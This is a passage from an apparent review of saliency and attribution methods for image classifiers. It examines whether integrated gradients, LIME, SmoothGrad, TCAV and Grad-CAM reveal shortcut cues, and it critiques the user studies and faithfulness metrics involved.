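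The formula for integrated gradients makes such a reversal likely because it multiplies the average derivative along the path by the pixel's difference from the reference. If the reference is zero and the average derivative keeps the same size, a watermark that brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.9 makes the score 2.25 times as large. In the reversed encoding, the pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.1 and the score shrinks to a sixth. The plain gradient doesn't include this multiplication. The study didn't test the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation. DeconvNet is closely related to guided backpropagation, so its result is the most relevant one for that method.

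A second experiment changed the lightness of entire photographs of animals and vehicles. In four of the five methods, brighter test images got more attribution on the lightness channel and darker ones got less, whatever the network had learned. With DeconvNet, attribution to lightness changed only when lightness had predicted the class in training. Both experiments used one standard type of convolutional network and ran the methods with default settings, so the result may not hold for other networks or tuned methods.

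### What the watermark result means for LIME

Clark and colleagues mention LIME as a method people trust to find informative features, but didn't test it. Their result doesn't directly apply to LIME, which computes its coefficients from the network's outputs alone. If hiding the watermark never changes the output, the watermark's coefficient should be near zero, however bright or sharp it is. LIME might therefore separate the first two training conditions better than integrated gradients did.

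LIME could also fail because of how it divides the image into segments and hides them. A thin, translucent logo may share a segment with a dog's ear, so hiding that segment removes both. Adebayo and colleagues ran segmentation algorithms on their images for a different method and found that the hospital tag became a distinct segment in only 25% of cases. Segmentation didn't work at all for stripes or blur. LIME could miss a blurred background too, because its default fill would hardly change it.

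The best evidence that LIME can mark a shortcut comes from the tests with birds and dogs, which had no control network, and from those with identification codes on scanned documents, where LIME's success depended on the segments. It is still unknown whether LIME also marks cues that the network ignores.

### Whether users notice and reject the network

In the 2020 study, 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog classifiers. They saw photographs alongside the classifier's breed predictions and explanation maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the classifier was ready to sell. In the shortcut version, each of ten breeds had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas. The experiment tested three methods but not LIME.

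| Maps shown | Average rating, normal network | Average rating, shortcut network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Most participants who judged the shortcut network said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. They had noticed something odd, but this answer doesn't show that they had identified the background as the cause. Adebayo and colleagues stress that people rejected this network less firmly than networks with other faults, where wrong labels revealed the faults.

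With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, ratings still fell substantially, by 1.5 and 1.8 points. With integrated gradients, people rated the shortcut network slightly higher than the normal one, even though this method had matched the planted background best in the test with birds and dogs. The two tests used different networks, but the contrast shows that a map can match a mask well without being useful to a person. The experiment had no group without maps, so the unusual photographs themselves may have lowered some ratings.

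The 2022 study included such a group among its 200 participants and warned some of them about possible false cues. SmoothGrad was the only attribution method it tested. The other explanations were TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images, and a list of the most influential training images. The table gives median ratings on the same scale.

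| Shown with the predictions | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the median for the shortcut network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which is not a rejection. The warning made no further difference with these maps. Only people who saw TCAV and had received the warning rejected the network. TCAV has an advantage here because it gives users a number for a named cue, while users of a map have to decide whether the cue's brightness means anything.

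### Judging accuracy from maps

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM in an online experiment. The experiment had no planted cue and measured only whether maps help people judge a classifier. Each person saw maps from one method. The analysis covers 166 graduates in information or communication technology (168 in the description of the sample), about half of whom had never used such maps.

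In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one ImageNet class with their maps. They estimated what percentage of that class a ResNet-50 classified correctly, then predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

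Grad-CAM did significantly better than LIME and guided backpropagation on the first task, but better than only LIME on the second. LIME and guided backpropagation did not differ significantly on either task. Trust and satisfaction were about the same in all three groups, so neither showed which maps helped people more.

Three photographs contain little information about a network's accuracy on a whole class. If the network gets 75% of a class right, someone who knows which of the three photographs it classified correctly, and uses the fraction it got right as their estimate, will still be off by 21 points on average. On the second task, a person who always answered "correct" would be wrong about a quarter of the time if the network's accuracy on those photographs was typical for a ResNet-50. Participants were wrong more often than that, and the experiment had no group without maps, so it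 compares the three methods with each other but doesn't show that any of them helped.

The presentation may also have favored Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues overlaid its maps on a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind LIME's maps and absent behind guided backpropagation's. All groups saw the original photograph directly above the map, which should reduce this advantage but may not remove it.

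### How the measures compare with people's judgments

Kares and colleagues also computed seven mathematical measures of the maps, four of which bear on localization or faithfulness.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
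| Share of attribution inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Monotonicity is the correlation between the pixels' scores and the network's output as the pixels are restored. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven measures, but Grad-CAM helped people most. Grad-CAM also ranks first by insertion, but last by the share inside the box. The paper may interpret another measure, sparseness, in the wrong direction. It treats low values as concise, but guided backpropagation has the highest sparseness and is also the most concise by the entropy measure.

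Within each method, Kares and colleagues checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored well. With LIME and guided backpropagation, people made smaller errors for classes with better deletion scores. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, they made smaller errors for classes whose maps had a larger share inside the box. Several other measures showed the opposite relationship. With LIME, for example, people made larger errors for classes with better insertion scores.

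All these associations come from the same 12 classes. The statistical model allows for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treats dozens of answers about one class as independent evidence about the maps. If people misjudged a few classes for unrelated reasons, such as an unfamiliar object, any measure that happened to be high or low for those classes could appear to matter.
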